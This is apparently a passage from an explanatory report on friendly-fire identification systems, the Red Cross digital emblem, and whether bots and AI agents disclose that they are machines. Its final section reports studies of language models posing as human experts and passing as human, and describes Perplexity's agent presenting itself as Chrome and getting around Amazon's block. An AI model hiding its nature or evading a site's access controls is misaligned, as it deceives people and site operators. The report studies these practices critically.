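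How a crew should treat a silent contact depends partly on how much time the crew has. Station HYPO describes ships under attack as having orders to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". A former US fighter pilot described the opposite rule in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. If the other aircraft doesn't send a friendly code, the pilot goes to look at it, and a transponder that is off is "not a basis to engage". The pilot's rule is clearly better when there is time to follow it, but a ship with a missile a minute away can't send anyone to look, and the Black Hawk case shows that even a close look can fail.

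### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The former pilot was commenting on the loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake during Iranian air, missile and drone attacks, and that the cause was under investigation. Jennings (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, noted that neither government had said which Kuwaiti unit fired.

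Press reports soon named one. The *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted by EurAsian Times, cited a US official who said that the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had launched three missiles at the jets. Unnamed sources also told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was probably responsible and that ground fire was no longer the leading theory. The former pilot thought the crews' survival suggested small heat-seeking missiles fired from behind. This is plausible, but on 5 March, New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) still described a Kuwaiti Patriot as the consensus explanation.

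Little new information was public by the autumn. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three jets as "destroyed by friendly fire" and gives no cause. The service works from open sources and has no access to classified damage assessments, as Air Force Times pointed out in May, so investigators may know more than they have published.

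This evidence does not establish that the Kuwait incident was an IFF failure. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that it was unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF on. Norsk Luftvern writes that it was working, but names no source. The blog also mentions a theory that Iran had jammed Kuwait's interrogators, but says most open-source analysts thought the Iranian jammers were too far away. The Kuwaiti pilot, if it was a pilot who fired, may have interrogated the F-15Es and received no reply, received a reply and missed it, or never interrogated them.

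Even less is known about an American F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) quotes CENTCOM's preliminary finding that another American aircraft had targeted it. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon will now replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting".

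### How much of the error is honest?

The *Gettysburg* and the Super Hornets belonged to the same navy and strike group. They had compatible equipment, access to the same keys and no reason to deceive each other, but the ship still shot down one of the jets. Nobody had broken the cipher, so a stronger one would not have prevented the loss.

These cases can't show how often IFF fails, because investigators write reports about the aircraft that crews shoot down, not the thousands that answer correctly and land. IFF may well have prevented far more deaths than its faults have caused. But the cases do show that a receiver needs to allow for innocent failures to reply, even among close allies.

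The error is also partly linked to deception. The crew of the *Vincennes* had reason to discount a civilian number because a hostile aircraft could have sent the same one. Under missile attack, the *Gettysburg*'s crew had less time to check and more to lose by waiting. An enemy can make accidental IFF failures deadlier without interfering with the system, by giving crews a reason to fire quickly.

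Better practice could prevent some of these accidents. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its strike group, and more time together might have exposed the faults. A rule that operators must tell the next watch when IFF is unreliable would take almost no effort to follow. In the example above, that warning would lower the crew's estimate of the probability that a silent contact is hostile from 95 per cent towards 2 per cent.

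### When the enemy asks the question

A transponder that replies to a friendly signal may also reply to an enemy's. In the Second World War, many British bomber crews left their IFF switched on over Germany because they believed it interfered with radar-controlled searchlights. German ground stations learned to trigger the sets and track the bombers by their replies. British night fighters later carried a device called Perfectos, which triggered the IFF sets of German fighters so that the British could track them. Over North Vietnam, American F-4s used equipment called Combat Tree to trigger the transponders of Soviet-built MiGs and find them beyond visual range.

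The Allies also worried that an enemy could capture a transponder and use it to pass as a friend, so they kept another IFF system in reserve in case Germany compromised the one in use. Encryption made captured equipment much less useful, since its signals could no longer pass as a friend's once its key expired.

An enemy could still exploit Mode 4 by recording a genuine challenge and transmitting it again. Aircraft with the same key would answer and give away their positions. Mode 5 includes the time in its calculations, so a recorded challenge soon becomes useless. It also spreads its signals over a wider range of frequencies, which makes them harder to detect and jam.

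But any reply is still a radio transmission, so a pilot close to the enemy may prefer to put the transponder on standby to avoid being detected. Friendly forces that challenge the aircraft then get no reply and may fire on it. Mode 5 partly solves this with a last-chance challenge, which a crew can send just before firing and a transponder can answer even on standby. It won't help an aircraft whose transponder has lost power, as the Tornado's may have.

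### A secret that can't go to an enemy

IFF would not help the captain in the strait with the relief boat. A real relief boat has no key, so it would not answer a Mode 5 challenge, and neither would a boat full of explosives. Silence would therefore not change her estimate.

The navy could lend keys to relief organisations, but every extra holder increases the chance of theft. If 100 boats each had a 1 per cent chance of losing their key in a given month, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one boat lost its key. The thief could then pose as a friend until the key changed.

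A separate key for relief boats would at least protect the navy's own aircraft. But a relief boat needs protection from both sides, so both would need its key to check its replies. Either side could then use the key to disguise an attack boat as a relief boat, and each would know the other could. The public-key signatures described earlier avoid this problem because an enemy can check a signature without being able to forge one.

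IFF was also built for aircraft that need to stay hidden from the enemy, so Mode 5 is designed to keep outsiders from triggering or even noticing a reply. A relief boat, however, needs its enemies to notice its sign. Some of IFF's methods would still help, such as challenges that expire quickly and a final check before firing. But any warship would have to be able to detect and verify the boat's sign, even if the warship's captain had never agreed to share a secret with anyone.

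## Can an enemy verify a protective sign? Digital emblems

The relief boat needs a sign that any warship can check and no attacker can forge. Since 2020 the ICRC has been developing one for computers, called the digital emblem. It would mark a hospital's server for military hackers much as a red cross on the roof marks the building for pilots. From several proposals, the ICRC chose ADEM, the Authentic Digital Emblem, whose lead designer is Linker, a researcher at ETH Zurich. Most security systems serve the people their owners want to let in, as Linker points out in the conference talk *The Digital Emblem* (2026), but the emblem has to serve attackers, because it works only if they look for it and believe it.

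### What the Red Cross wants to mark

The law of armed conflict already protects hospitals' computers. D'Cunha and Vignati, two ICRC advisers, explain that a party to a conflict breaks the law if it deletes patient data or interferes with medical equipment. A digital emblem would help an attacker who is willing to spare a hospital but can't tell which computers belong to one. It would not add to the legal protection or block an attack. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (Liskij, Ding and colleagues, 2025) quotes an ICRC scenario in which a state's malware spreads by itself through computers that manage its enemy's military supplies. The state discovers that some of the computers carry emblems and belong to a hospital, so it changes the malware to avoid them.

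The ICRC wants to mark the computers of military and civilian medical services, the ICRC itself, and the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies, along with some computers that national societies use. Marked equipment must serve only protected purposes. A rented server that holds both a hospital's records and an army's payroll could not carry an emblem, so some hospitals would have to move their data before using one.

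In October 2024 the states party to the Geneva Conventions, meeting with the Red Cross and Red Crescent societies, adopted a resolution encouraging the ICRC to keep consulting them about a digital emblem, but they did not adopt the emblem itself. An IETF working group began drafting technical standards in July 2025, after a delay that Ermert, in *DIEM*, attributes to disagreement over how many kinds of user to include. The group's July 2026 requirements draft, *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues), also covers diplomatic pouches, the press and protected wetlands.

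The IETF charter *Digital Emblems (diem)* requires the group to finish the requirements, then an overall architecture, before it finishes a protocol. The first protocol will cover only things with a domain name, whose emblems a computer can look up in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names. This won't help the captain in the strait much, since a radar echo doesn't contain a domain name.

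The prototype had its first test with NATO in a 2025 military exercise, and the ICRC presented it in Geneva on 9 July 2026. According to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* (2026), further testing will take several years. States would then have to amend an annex to Additional Protocol I or negotiate a new protocol, which would take longer. Until they do, the specific rules against misusing the red cross will not fully apply to its digital version. La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026) reported that it is also undecided who would certify an organisation as humanitarian.

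### What an attacker needs from an emblem

An army has no reason to respect emblems that its enemy can put on anything. Fainchtein and colleagues therefore require authentication, so that an attacker can confirm that an authorized organisation issued the emblem for that particular machine.

The army also has to be able to check for an emblem without being detected, just as a pilot can look at a red cross on a hospital roof without anyone inside knowing. If a server's owner could detect every check, he could put emblems on his machines to alert him to intruders. The ICRC calls the solution covert inspection.

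Covert inspection is difficult with DNS. In 2024, Linker, Basin and colleagues concluded in *Problem Statement for a Digital Emblem* that a server should send its emblem without being asked, but a DNS lookup is a request. Ordinary visitors to a hospital's website need its address but not its emblem, so a request for the emblem suggests that someone is choosing targets. An army could send the request through a large public DNS service, which would hide who asked but not that someone had asked. If search engines and researchers fetched the emblem hundreds of times a day, one more request would reveal nothing. Fainchtein and colleagues accept that hiding among enough other requests may be sufficient for some uses.

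The ICRC also insists that no central body should control who uses the emblem. The law already leaves that decision to each state or other party to a conflict. D'Cunha and Vignati want the authority responsible for a hospital to be able to decide immediately when and where to show its sign. But if every party can authorize emblems, some will authorize false ones. Linker and colleagues therefore add accountability, meaning that others can prove who issued an emblem.

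Finally, emblems must be removable. A field hospital can take down its flag if the flag starts to draw fire, and Fainchtein and colleagues want the same for servers. Under their high standard, nobody should be able to tell afterwards that a server ever had an emblem. This conflicts with accountability, because anyone who saved a signed emblem can prove that the server once carried one. The draft leaves the compromise to the designers of each kind of emblem, who must specify when it is acceptable for someone to find out later.

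Covert inspection prevents a hospital from proving that an attacker read its emblem, because a system that recorded readers would no longer be covert. After an attack, the hospital might be able to prove only that the emblem was available at the time. The attacker can still claim not to have seen it, although the law obliges armed forces to check.

### ADEM, step by step

ADEM uses the public-key signatures described earlier. Suppose a hospital in a country at war keeps its patient records on a server called records.hospital.example. Following Linker (2026), in *ADEM Core Specification*, it would mark the server like this:

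1. The hospital creates a main key and obtains an ordinary web certificate for a domain name that contains the key's fingerprint. The certificate goes into public logs, which already exist to expose wrongly issued web certificates. The hospital can't later deny having used that key.
2. The health ministry, which has published its own key in the same way, signs an endorsement. This attests that the main key belongs to the hospital and that the hospital may issue emblems. The ministry can limit the endorsement to certain addresses and cap how long an emblem lasts.
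3. The hospital uses its main key to endorse a working key. It can then lock the main key away.
4. The hospital signs an emblem for the server with the working key.
5. The server distributes the emblem and the endorsements. It could do this through DNS, while setting up an encrypted connection, or in short messages that it sends unprompted.

Without the technical notation, the server would give out something like this:

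```
EMBLEM       protects:   records.hospital.example
             valid:      1 March to 31 March
             signed by:  hospital, working key

ENDORSEMENT  endorses:   hospital's working key
             signed by:  hospital, main key

ENDORSEMENT  endorses:   hospital's main key
             limits:     addresses under hospital.example,
                         emblems of 31 days or less
             signed by:  health ministry
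```

Suppose an enemy cyber unit finds the server while mapping a network that also carries military traffic. The unit plans to release a program that wipes every disk it reaches. Its software receives the emblem and checks all three signatures. It confirms that each key endorses the next, that nothing has expired, that the server's address is within the ministry's limits, and that the hospital's main key is in the public logs. If someone had copied the emblem to supplies.army.example, the check would fail because the emblem names a different server.

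The specification grades the result. The best grade, "endorsed-trusted", requires the unit to have trusted an endorser's key beforehand. An allied unit might trust the ministry, but an enemy unit probably doesn't, so its result is "endorsed-untrusted". The enemy unit then knows that the ministry vouched for the hospital, but has to decide whether to believe the ministry. Linker gives no firm rule for choosing whom to trust.

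A neutral state or an aid organisation could add its own endorsement. Suppose the unit finds 100 servers with valid emblems from the ministry, and 10 of them are really military. Each emblem is 90 per cent likely to be accurate. If a neutral body has also endorsed 59 of the accurate emblems and mistakenly endorsed one false one, an emblem with both endorsements is 98 per cent likely to be accurate. Of the other 40 emblems, only 31, or about 78 per cent, are accurate. A small clinic that the neutral body hasn't had time to inspect would therefore look more suspicious than before.

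### What the evidence of misuse is worth

If the unit later finds missile data on the "hospital" server, it has good evidence against the people who marked the server, because the emblem can be traced to the hospital's main key and the ministry's key, both of which are on public record.

The logs don't record what the server was used for, though. The unit would have to prove that itself, probably by admitting it had broken in and perhaps by revealing how. Many armies would prefer to say nothing and stop respecting that ministry's emblems. The ministry would then avoid a public accusation, but its real hospitals would lose the benefit of their emblems.

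Linker and colleagues describe two other kinds of misuse. A government might mark the equipment it uses to censor the internet, or a cloud company might mark its whole network by accident because a hospital rents part of it. They suggest that attackers also watch how a marked machine behaves. For instance, an attacker would have good reason to doubt the emblem of a supposed patient-records server that exchanged data only with radar stations.

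### A real emblem on the wrong machine

ADEM identifies a server by its address, but whoever runs the network decides which machine answers at that address. Liskij and colleagues consider an administrator working for one side in the conflict who wants to protect an army server. He can give it the hospital server's address, or route its traffic through the hospital's machine so that outsiders see only that machine. Every signature would still be valid, and remote attestation alone would not expose the trick, as with the boat that relays challenges to a computer on shore.

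Their solution is the oblivious digital token, and it starts from the assumption that the attacker has already planted a small spy program on the computer it is considering. The attacker wants to know whether this program is running on a machine that a neutral organisation has marked. The neutral organisation has installed its own software in a secure area of the machine's processor, which the administrator can't alter or look into. The check works as follows:

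1. The spy program opens an ordinary encrypted connection to a server that the attacker controls. On a marked machine, the secure software takes part in setting up every such connection, whichever program opens it.
2. The two ends of the connection calculate a shared secret, as they always do. The secure software uses the secret to choose a few places in the spy program's memory, reads them, and condenses their contents into a number, w.
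3. The attacker knows what its own program should have in those places and calculates the number it expects, w′.
4. The secure software and the attacker's server compare w with w′ without revealing either, and the secure software signs its part of the exchange.

If the two numbers match, the spy program and the secure software are on the same machine. An administrator who wanted to pass off an army server as the hospital's would have to copy the right pieces of memory to the hospital's machine before the secure software read them. He doesn't know which pieces it will read, and if he interrupts it to find out, the processor records the interruption. Liskij and colleagues argue that copying all of every program's memory would be impractical, since each program can use hundreds of megabytes.

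The comparison in step 4 uses a kind of arithmetic in which anyone can raise a number to a power but nobody can feasibly work out the power from the result. Both sides know a public number, g. The secure software sends a random number, u. The attacker picks a secret s and replies with

v = g^s × u^w′

The secure software picks its own secret t and returns two numbers:

y = g^t and z = v^t × u^(−wt)

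Substituting v into z gives z = g^(st) × u^((w′ − w)t). If w and w′ are equal, the last factor is 1 and z equals y^s, which the attacker can check because it knows s. If they differ, that factor hides w, and the attacker learns only that its guess was wrong. This prevents the attacker from using the emblem to read the hospital's memory.

The check is covert because the attacker disguises v as the random number that every server must send when it sets up an encrypted connection. The secure software sends a token over every connection, so it can't detect which server is checking one. Even an administrator who knew all the software's secrets could not tell a check from ordinary traffic, although he might find the spy program by other means.

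In tests, setting up a connection took about 164 milliseconds on a marked machine, compared with 20 on an ordinary one. The prototype also disrupted connections to servers that use OpenSSL, a common encryption library, because OpenSSL's developers had removed the feature that carries the token. Liskij and colleagues propose sending the token in another kind of message.

### What the tokens assume about each side

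Liskij and colleagues treat both sides as hostile. In their model, the administrator controls the network and all the ordinary software, and wants to fake protection and catch spies. They assume he cannot break into the secure area of the processor. As with the security chips discussed earlier, this assumption may be optimistic, and he could clone the emblem with a stolen key.

The paper assumes an attacker who wants to obey the law but would also exploit the emblem to learn about the target. The attacker must be able to break into computers unnoticed, which the paper considers realistic for a state. The paper doesn't try to stop an attacker from falsely claiming that an emblem was missing. A failed check also doesn't prove that a machine is unprotected, because the administrator could have blocked the token.

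With this method, an attacker has to break into a hospital's computer before finding out that it should be left alone. D'Cunha and Vignati say that the duty to respect medical units includes not interfering with their work, and they count compromising the ICRC's databases as a violation. A spy program that only checks for an emblem might be tolerable, but the hospital could not know that this was all it did.

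The neutral organisation also has to be honest. That is a reasonable assumption if the ICRC installs the secure software on its own laptops. But most hospitals in a war depend on one side's government, and if the health ministry installed the software, it could install it on an army server too. The tokens would then prove only that the ministry had marked the machine, which the enemy could already learn from ADEM. They also would not stop an army from running its supply software directly on a marked machine.

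### A red cross for missiles and drones

A long-range missile or drone may strike without anyone looking at the target first. In *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023) propose signs that the weapon's sensors could detect. They note that attacks hit medical facilities in Kunduz in 2015 and al-Atareb in 2021 even though the warring parties had received the coordinates of protected sites.

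In one design, a hospital transmits a special radar signal. An approaching weapon uses the signal and its own GPS position to locate the hospital, then checks a database for a protected site registered there. Next, it sends a radio query to an electronic tag at the hospital. If the tag responds, the weapon has to break off and leave the area. If one of the signals is missing, a human could decide.

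The weapon may not have long to verify the emblem. By the paper's estimate, the best tags work at up to about 2 kilometres, which a missile flying at 250 metres a second would cover in eight seconds. The weapon might also have no GPS or database link, since armies jam both. Storage is another problem, because a standard digital certificate takes up one to two kilobytes and a simple tag holds about one kilobyte.

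Hinck and colleagues make a more unusual proposal for protecting people on the move. Every portable weapon would carry a tag, and drones would spare anyone without one. Having no signal would mean "protected", the reverse of its usual meaning in IFF. A soldier could gain this protection by removing the tag from his rifle, which would also stop the tag from helping enemy drones find him. The proposal would require every country to tag all its existing weapons.

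They also suggest training software to recognize wounded or surrendering soldiers from their posture in drone video. This would help people who have no transmitter, but a healthy soldier can lie down and pretend to be wounded.

Hinck and colleagues acknowledge that misuse would be hard to detect, which is the main problem with their proposal. People can photograph a red cross on an ammunition truck, but they can't see a false radio signal. A drone that turns away from one may never report it, so even its operators might not know that the signal had saved a target. If nobody can detect or punish misuse, they ask, "why trust the emblem in the first place?" In the earlier formula, the chance of detection, p, is close to zero, so even a huge penalty would deter almost nobody.

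Drones could record every emblem they obey and send the record home when they next have a connection. Suppose each drone that turns away from a false emblem has a 5 per cent chance of leading analysts to discover it, perhaps by comparing the drone's report with satellite images. A false emblem that turned away one drone would probably go undetected. After 20 drones, the probability of discovery would be 64 per cent, assuming the chances are independent. Reporting would therefore be more likely to expose a false emblem that protects the same place for months than one that an army switches on for a single night.

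Hinck and colleagues would prefer a central, neutral authority such as the ICRC to decide who may use the emblem. It could cancel a misused emblem, or even every emblem belonging to an offending side. An enemy might well trust such a body more than the hospital's own ministry. But cancelling one side's emblems would also remove them from its honest hospitals, and the ICRC would have to judge a government whose permission it needs to reach the wounded. ADEM is a reasonable compromise, since a neutral organisation can endorse a hospital without being able to forbid anyone else's emblem.

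Even if an emblem were perfect, the weapon's owner would still control whether the weapon recognized it. As Hinck and colleagues point out, a state could switch off the recognition software and blame a fault. It could also jam a hospital's radar signal.

### Is an emblem a list of soft targets?

Hospitals and aid organisations often have weak computer security and valuable data. Stéphane Duguin, who runs a Geneva foundation concerned with cyberattacks on such organisations, told Swissinfo that they are "easy targets" for criminals seeking ransoms and for states that oppose their work. An emblem might help these attackers find the organisations. Fainchtein and colleagues concede that an emblem may sometimes make an attack more likely, so they want emblems to be removable.

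Laurent Gisel of the ICRC replies that people could have raised the same fear in 1864, when states adopted the red cross. They might have expected armies to fire more at ambulances that were easier to recognize, but he says "the opposite proved true". This is encouraging, though he gives no figures. The comparison is also imperfect, because a nineteenth-century gunner had to be near an ambulance to see its flag, while a criminal on another continent could scan the internet for emblems overnight. The criminal would not be fighting in the war, and might expect nothing in return for sparing anyone.

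Many targets are easy to find without an emblem. A server called records.hospital.example is recognizable by its name. In 2022 hackers broke into ICRC servers holding data on more than 515,000 people, using code written to run only on those servers. They knew whose servers they were attacking, and SecurityWeek noted that an emblem would probably have done little to prevent the attack. An emblem reveals the most about machines that don't otherwise look medical, such as a backup server with only a number for a name, but a careful army is also most likely to hit those machines by mistake.

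Whether to mark such a machine depends on who is likely to attack it. Suppose that in a war zone, military malware accidentally damages 10 per cent of a hospital's unmarked servers each year and deliberate attacks hit another 5 per cent. If emblems cut the accidents to 4 per cent but raise deliberate attacks to 8 per cent, the total falls from 15 to 12 per cent, and marking is worthwhile. In a peaceful country where accidents affect only 1 per cent of servers and deliberate attacks still affect 5 per cent, the same proportional changes would raise the total from 6 to 8.4 per cent. A hospital there would do better to prepare its keys but leave the emblem off until a war begins.

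Even preparing the keys for ADEM leaves a public trace. The web certificate for an organisation's main key contains the label "adem-configuration", so anyone could search the logs for that label and list the organisations that have set up emblems. The list would not include their individual servers, but the organisations would stay on it after taking their emblems down. Hospitals could make the list less useful to criminals by registering keys routinely, whether or not they expected a war, since a list of nearly every hospital would give criminals little they couldn't find in a telephone directory.

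## Do bots and AI agents disclose themselves when it costs them?

A hospital displays an emblem in the hope that attackers will spare it, but a chatbot that admits to being a machine may lose a sale, and a shopping agent that identifies itself may lose access to the shop. Laws require some of these disclosures, but mainly when the machine is talking to a person.

### What the law requires, and of whom

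The main American and European rules differ in what triggers them:

| Law | When a machine has to be identified | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| California bot law (in force 2019) | A bot would otherwise mislead someone online in order to sell something or influence a vote | Up to $2,500 per violation, under a separate law |
| Utah (2024, narrowed in 2025) | A customer clearly asks, or a licensed professional uses AI in a high-risk exchange | Up to $2,500 per violation |
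| Maine (2025) | A business's chatbot could lead a reasonable consumer to think it is human | The state's unfair-trade law applies |
| New York, AI companions (2025) | At the start of a conversation, and every three hours if it continues | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California, AI companions (2026) | A reasonable user could mistake the companion for a human; known minors also get regular reminders | Users can sue for $1,000 per violation, or their actual losses if higher |
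| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) (August 2026) | An AI system deals directly with a person, unless its nature is obvious | Up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover |

California's bot law has no penalty of its own, so the attorney general has to rely on the state's general law against unfair competition. Prosecutors have brought no well-known case under the bot law in more than seven years. The law is also narrow, so a bot that hides its nature to make friends or argue about a film does not break it.

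The European duty applies whether or not a sale or a vote is involved. The company that supplies the system must design it so that people learn they are dealing with AI. An amendment to the AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed most of the rules on high-risk AI to December 2027 or August 2028, but Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin’ to Me?* describes the transparency duties as largely untouched. They have applied since 2 August 2026, and Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms that their substance hasn't changed.

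The amendment did give some suppliers extra time to meet one requirement. Article 50(2) requires AI-generated audio, images, video and text to carry a machine-readable mark. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), suppliers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The mark lets software detect that a text is artificial, but it doesn't replace the duty to inform a person in a conversation. The Act's supervision and enforcement provisions also took effect on 2 August, as Massa, Grech and Scicluna note, so regulators have had only four months to bring a case.

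All the laws in the table protect people. If an agent makes a reservation through a restaurant's website, it deals only with a server, and the only person involved is the user who sent it. If it phones the restaurant instead, Article 50 covers whoever answers. The bills on stealth crawlers described earlier would give website operators a similar right to know.

### What honesty costs

The best-known measurement of the cost of disclosure comes from telephone sales. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a Chinese financial company to a call from a human or a chatbot. When the chatbot did not disclose that it was a bot, it sold as well as proficient staff and four times as well as inexperienced ones. Disclosure at the start of the call reduced purchases by almost 80 per cent. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot found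 the same chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) found a similar effect outside sales. Volunteers played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. The researchers told them, sometimes falsely, that their partner was a human or a bot. The bots were better than humans at getting volunteers to cooperate, but only if the volunteers believed the bots were human.

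Both experiments predate large language models, and people may have become more used to dealing with machines since. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) tested this with 3,552 people in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*. Players in several two-person games could let ChatGPT decide for them. When people knew that ChatGPT was deciding for their partner, they became less fair, trusting and cooperative. When they weren't sure, they behaved as they did towards humans. This gave players a reason to hide their use of ChatGPT, and they responded to it by handing over more decisions when the other side would not find out.

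Disclosing that an AI wrote a message doesn't always make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. The arguments moved opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average. Most readers believed the label naming an AI or a human expert as the writer, but the labels didn't significantly affect how far their opinions moved. Unlike a borrower, who has to rely on the lender's salesperson, a reader can judge an argument without relying on its writer.

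*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on trust in people who use AI at work. People who disclosed their AI use were trusted less, but people who were exposed by someone else lost even more trust. Concealment is therefore the better choice only if exposure is unlikely enough, as in the first section's formula.

A rough calculation suggests that a bot's owner profits from hiding its nature only if detection is very unlikely. Suppose a bot makes 1,000 sales calls and earns its owner $50 per sale. It sells to 200 people if it hides that it is a bot and to 40 if it doesn't, which is about the drop Luo and colleagues measured. Hiding is worth $8,000, or $8 a call. If a regulator could collect $2,500 for each deceptive call it detected, the owner would lose money by hiding if the regulator detected more than about one call in 300. So the fines are already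 large enough to deter a company that expects any serious enforcement.

### What machines do in practice

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found no documentation that 21 of them identify themselves by default, either to users or to outsiders. At least six used browser names or internet addresses that made them look like ordinary human visitors. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests. The index relies largely on what companies publish, so some of the 21 may disclose more than their documentation shows.

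Traffic measurements are less encouraging. For *Good Bot, Bad Bot* (2021), Li, Azad and colleagues set up 100 websites that no human had a reason to visit and recorded 26.4 million requests over seven months. They compared the name each visitor gave with technical details of how it opened an encrypted connection, which differ between a real browser and a simple script. More than 86 per cent of the bots claimed to be Firefox or Chrome but were running on basic tools. Empty websites attract people looking for security holes, so this figure overstates lying among bots in general. The method would also miss an agent that operates a real browser, as Perplexity's does.

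Language models often pose as human if their instructions give them a human role. *Self-Transparency Failures in Expert-Persona LLMs* (Diep, 2025) reports 19,200 trials in which 16 downloadable models were given professional roles and asked where their expertise came from. Models playing a financial adviser said they were AI in about a third of first answers, but those playing a neurosurgeon did so in under 4 per cent. The rate ranged from less than 3 per cent to more than 70 per cent depending on the model, and larger models didn't reliably disclose more often.

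Diep's questions were indirect, so a model could avoid disclosure without flatly denying that it was an AI. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. In a follow-up, disclosure rose from about 24 to 66 per cent when the instructions expressly allowed the model to reveal its nature. The models could disclose, but whether they did depended largely on whoever wrote the instructions. That is a good reason for lawmakers to put the duty to disclose on the company that deploys a chatbot.

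People can't be relied on to recognize a machine that doesn't disclose itself. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had people chat with a human and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then pick the human. They picked GPT-4.5 73 per cent of the time when it played a human character.

### Amazon's rule and Perplexity's refusal

The biggest legal fight over disclosure so far is about a machine that didn't identify itself to another machine. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet, whose optional Assistant can shop for the user, including by placing orders from inside the user's Amazon account. The Assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click.

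Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* explains that the terms also bar agents from customers' accounts and allow them only in the public parts of the site. An agent that identified itself while in a customer's account would therefore reveal that it was breaking the terms.

In a letter to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, Amazon said that an earlier Perplexity service had placed customers' orders through a few accounts that Perplexity managed (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). According to the letter, Perplexity agreed in November 2024 to stop this and to keep its agents out of Amazon's store until the companies had agreed on terms. Amazon said that in August 2025 it noticed Comet's agent identifying itself as Google Chrome, and that Perplexity refused its request to identify the agent.

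Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August. Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got around it, according to the complaint quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. The complaint also alleges that a Perplexity executive denied that Comet was "agentic", although the company advertised it that way. Amazon raised the matter with Srinivas twice in September, sent its letter on 31 October, and sued in November.

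Perplexity answered in public that Amazon was "blocking user choice with litigious bullying", as Digital Commerce 360 (2025) quoted it.

The dispute was over Comet's User-Agent string, which is the same as Chrome's. Amazon wanted a string that showed when the user had switched on an AI agent, and had said it would use that string to block the Assistant, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026).

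### The injunction and the appeal

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law. The CFAA punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. The first court had to consider whose permission counted, because customers had let the Assistant into their accounts but Amazon had not.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. It barred Perplexity from using its agents in Amazon's protected systems and required the company to delete the customer data the agents had collected there. The order never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it on 17 March during Perplexity's appeal (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*,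 2026).

On 4 August a panel of three judges overturned the injunction. It held that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, so it didn't decide the question of permission. The Act applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and the panel called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The person was the customer, whose computer exchanged every message with Amazon. Perplexity's servers communicated only with the customer's computer.

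The panel added that it should resolve any ambiguity in the law against criminal liability. It worried that Amazon's theory could make customers criminally liable for using an AI browser. It also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, because an assistant that missed the best price would mostly annoy the customer who had chosen it, and Amazon had offered limited evidence of a security risk. The judges wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

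According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to apply the CFAA to AI agents. Amazon asked the court to rehear the case, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against "rogue actions" by agents (MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

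### What the judges did not decide about disclosure

The panel knew that Perplexity had declined to use an identifying string, but it did not base its decision on that. If the customer is the one accessing Amazon, then Perplexity isn't, whatever name Comet sends. The judges did not hold that an AI agent may lawfully pose as Chrome, or that Amazon is barred from demanding identification. They noted in a footnote that the outcome doesn't prevent Amazon from controlling access through its terms of service.

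Amazon had also accused Perplexity of accessing its computers with intent to defraud, by disguising the agent's requests as a customer's. That claim comes closest to treating the disguise itself as the wrong, but it also requires proof of access, so it faces the same obstacle.

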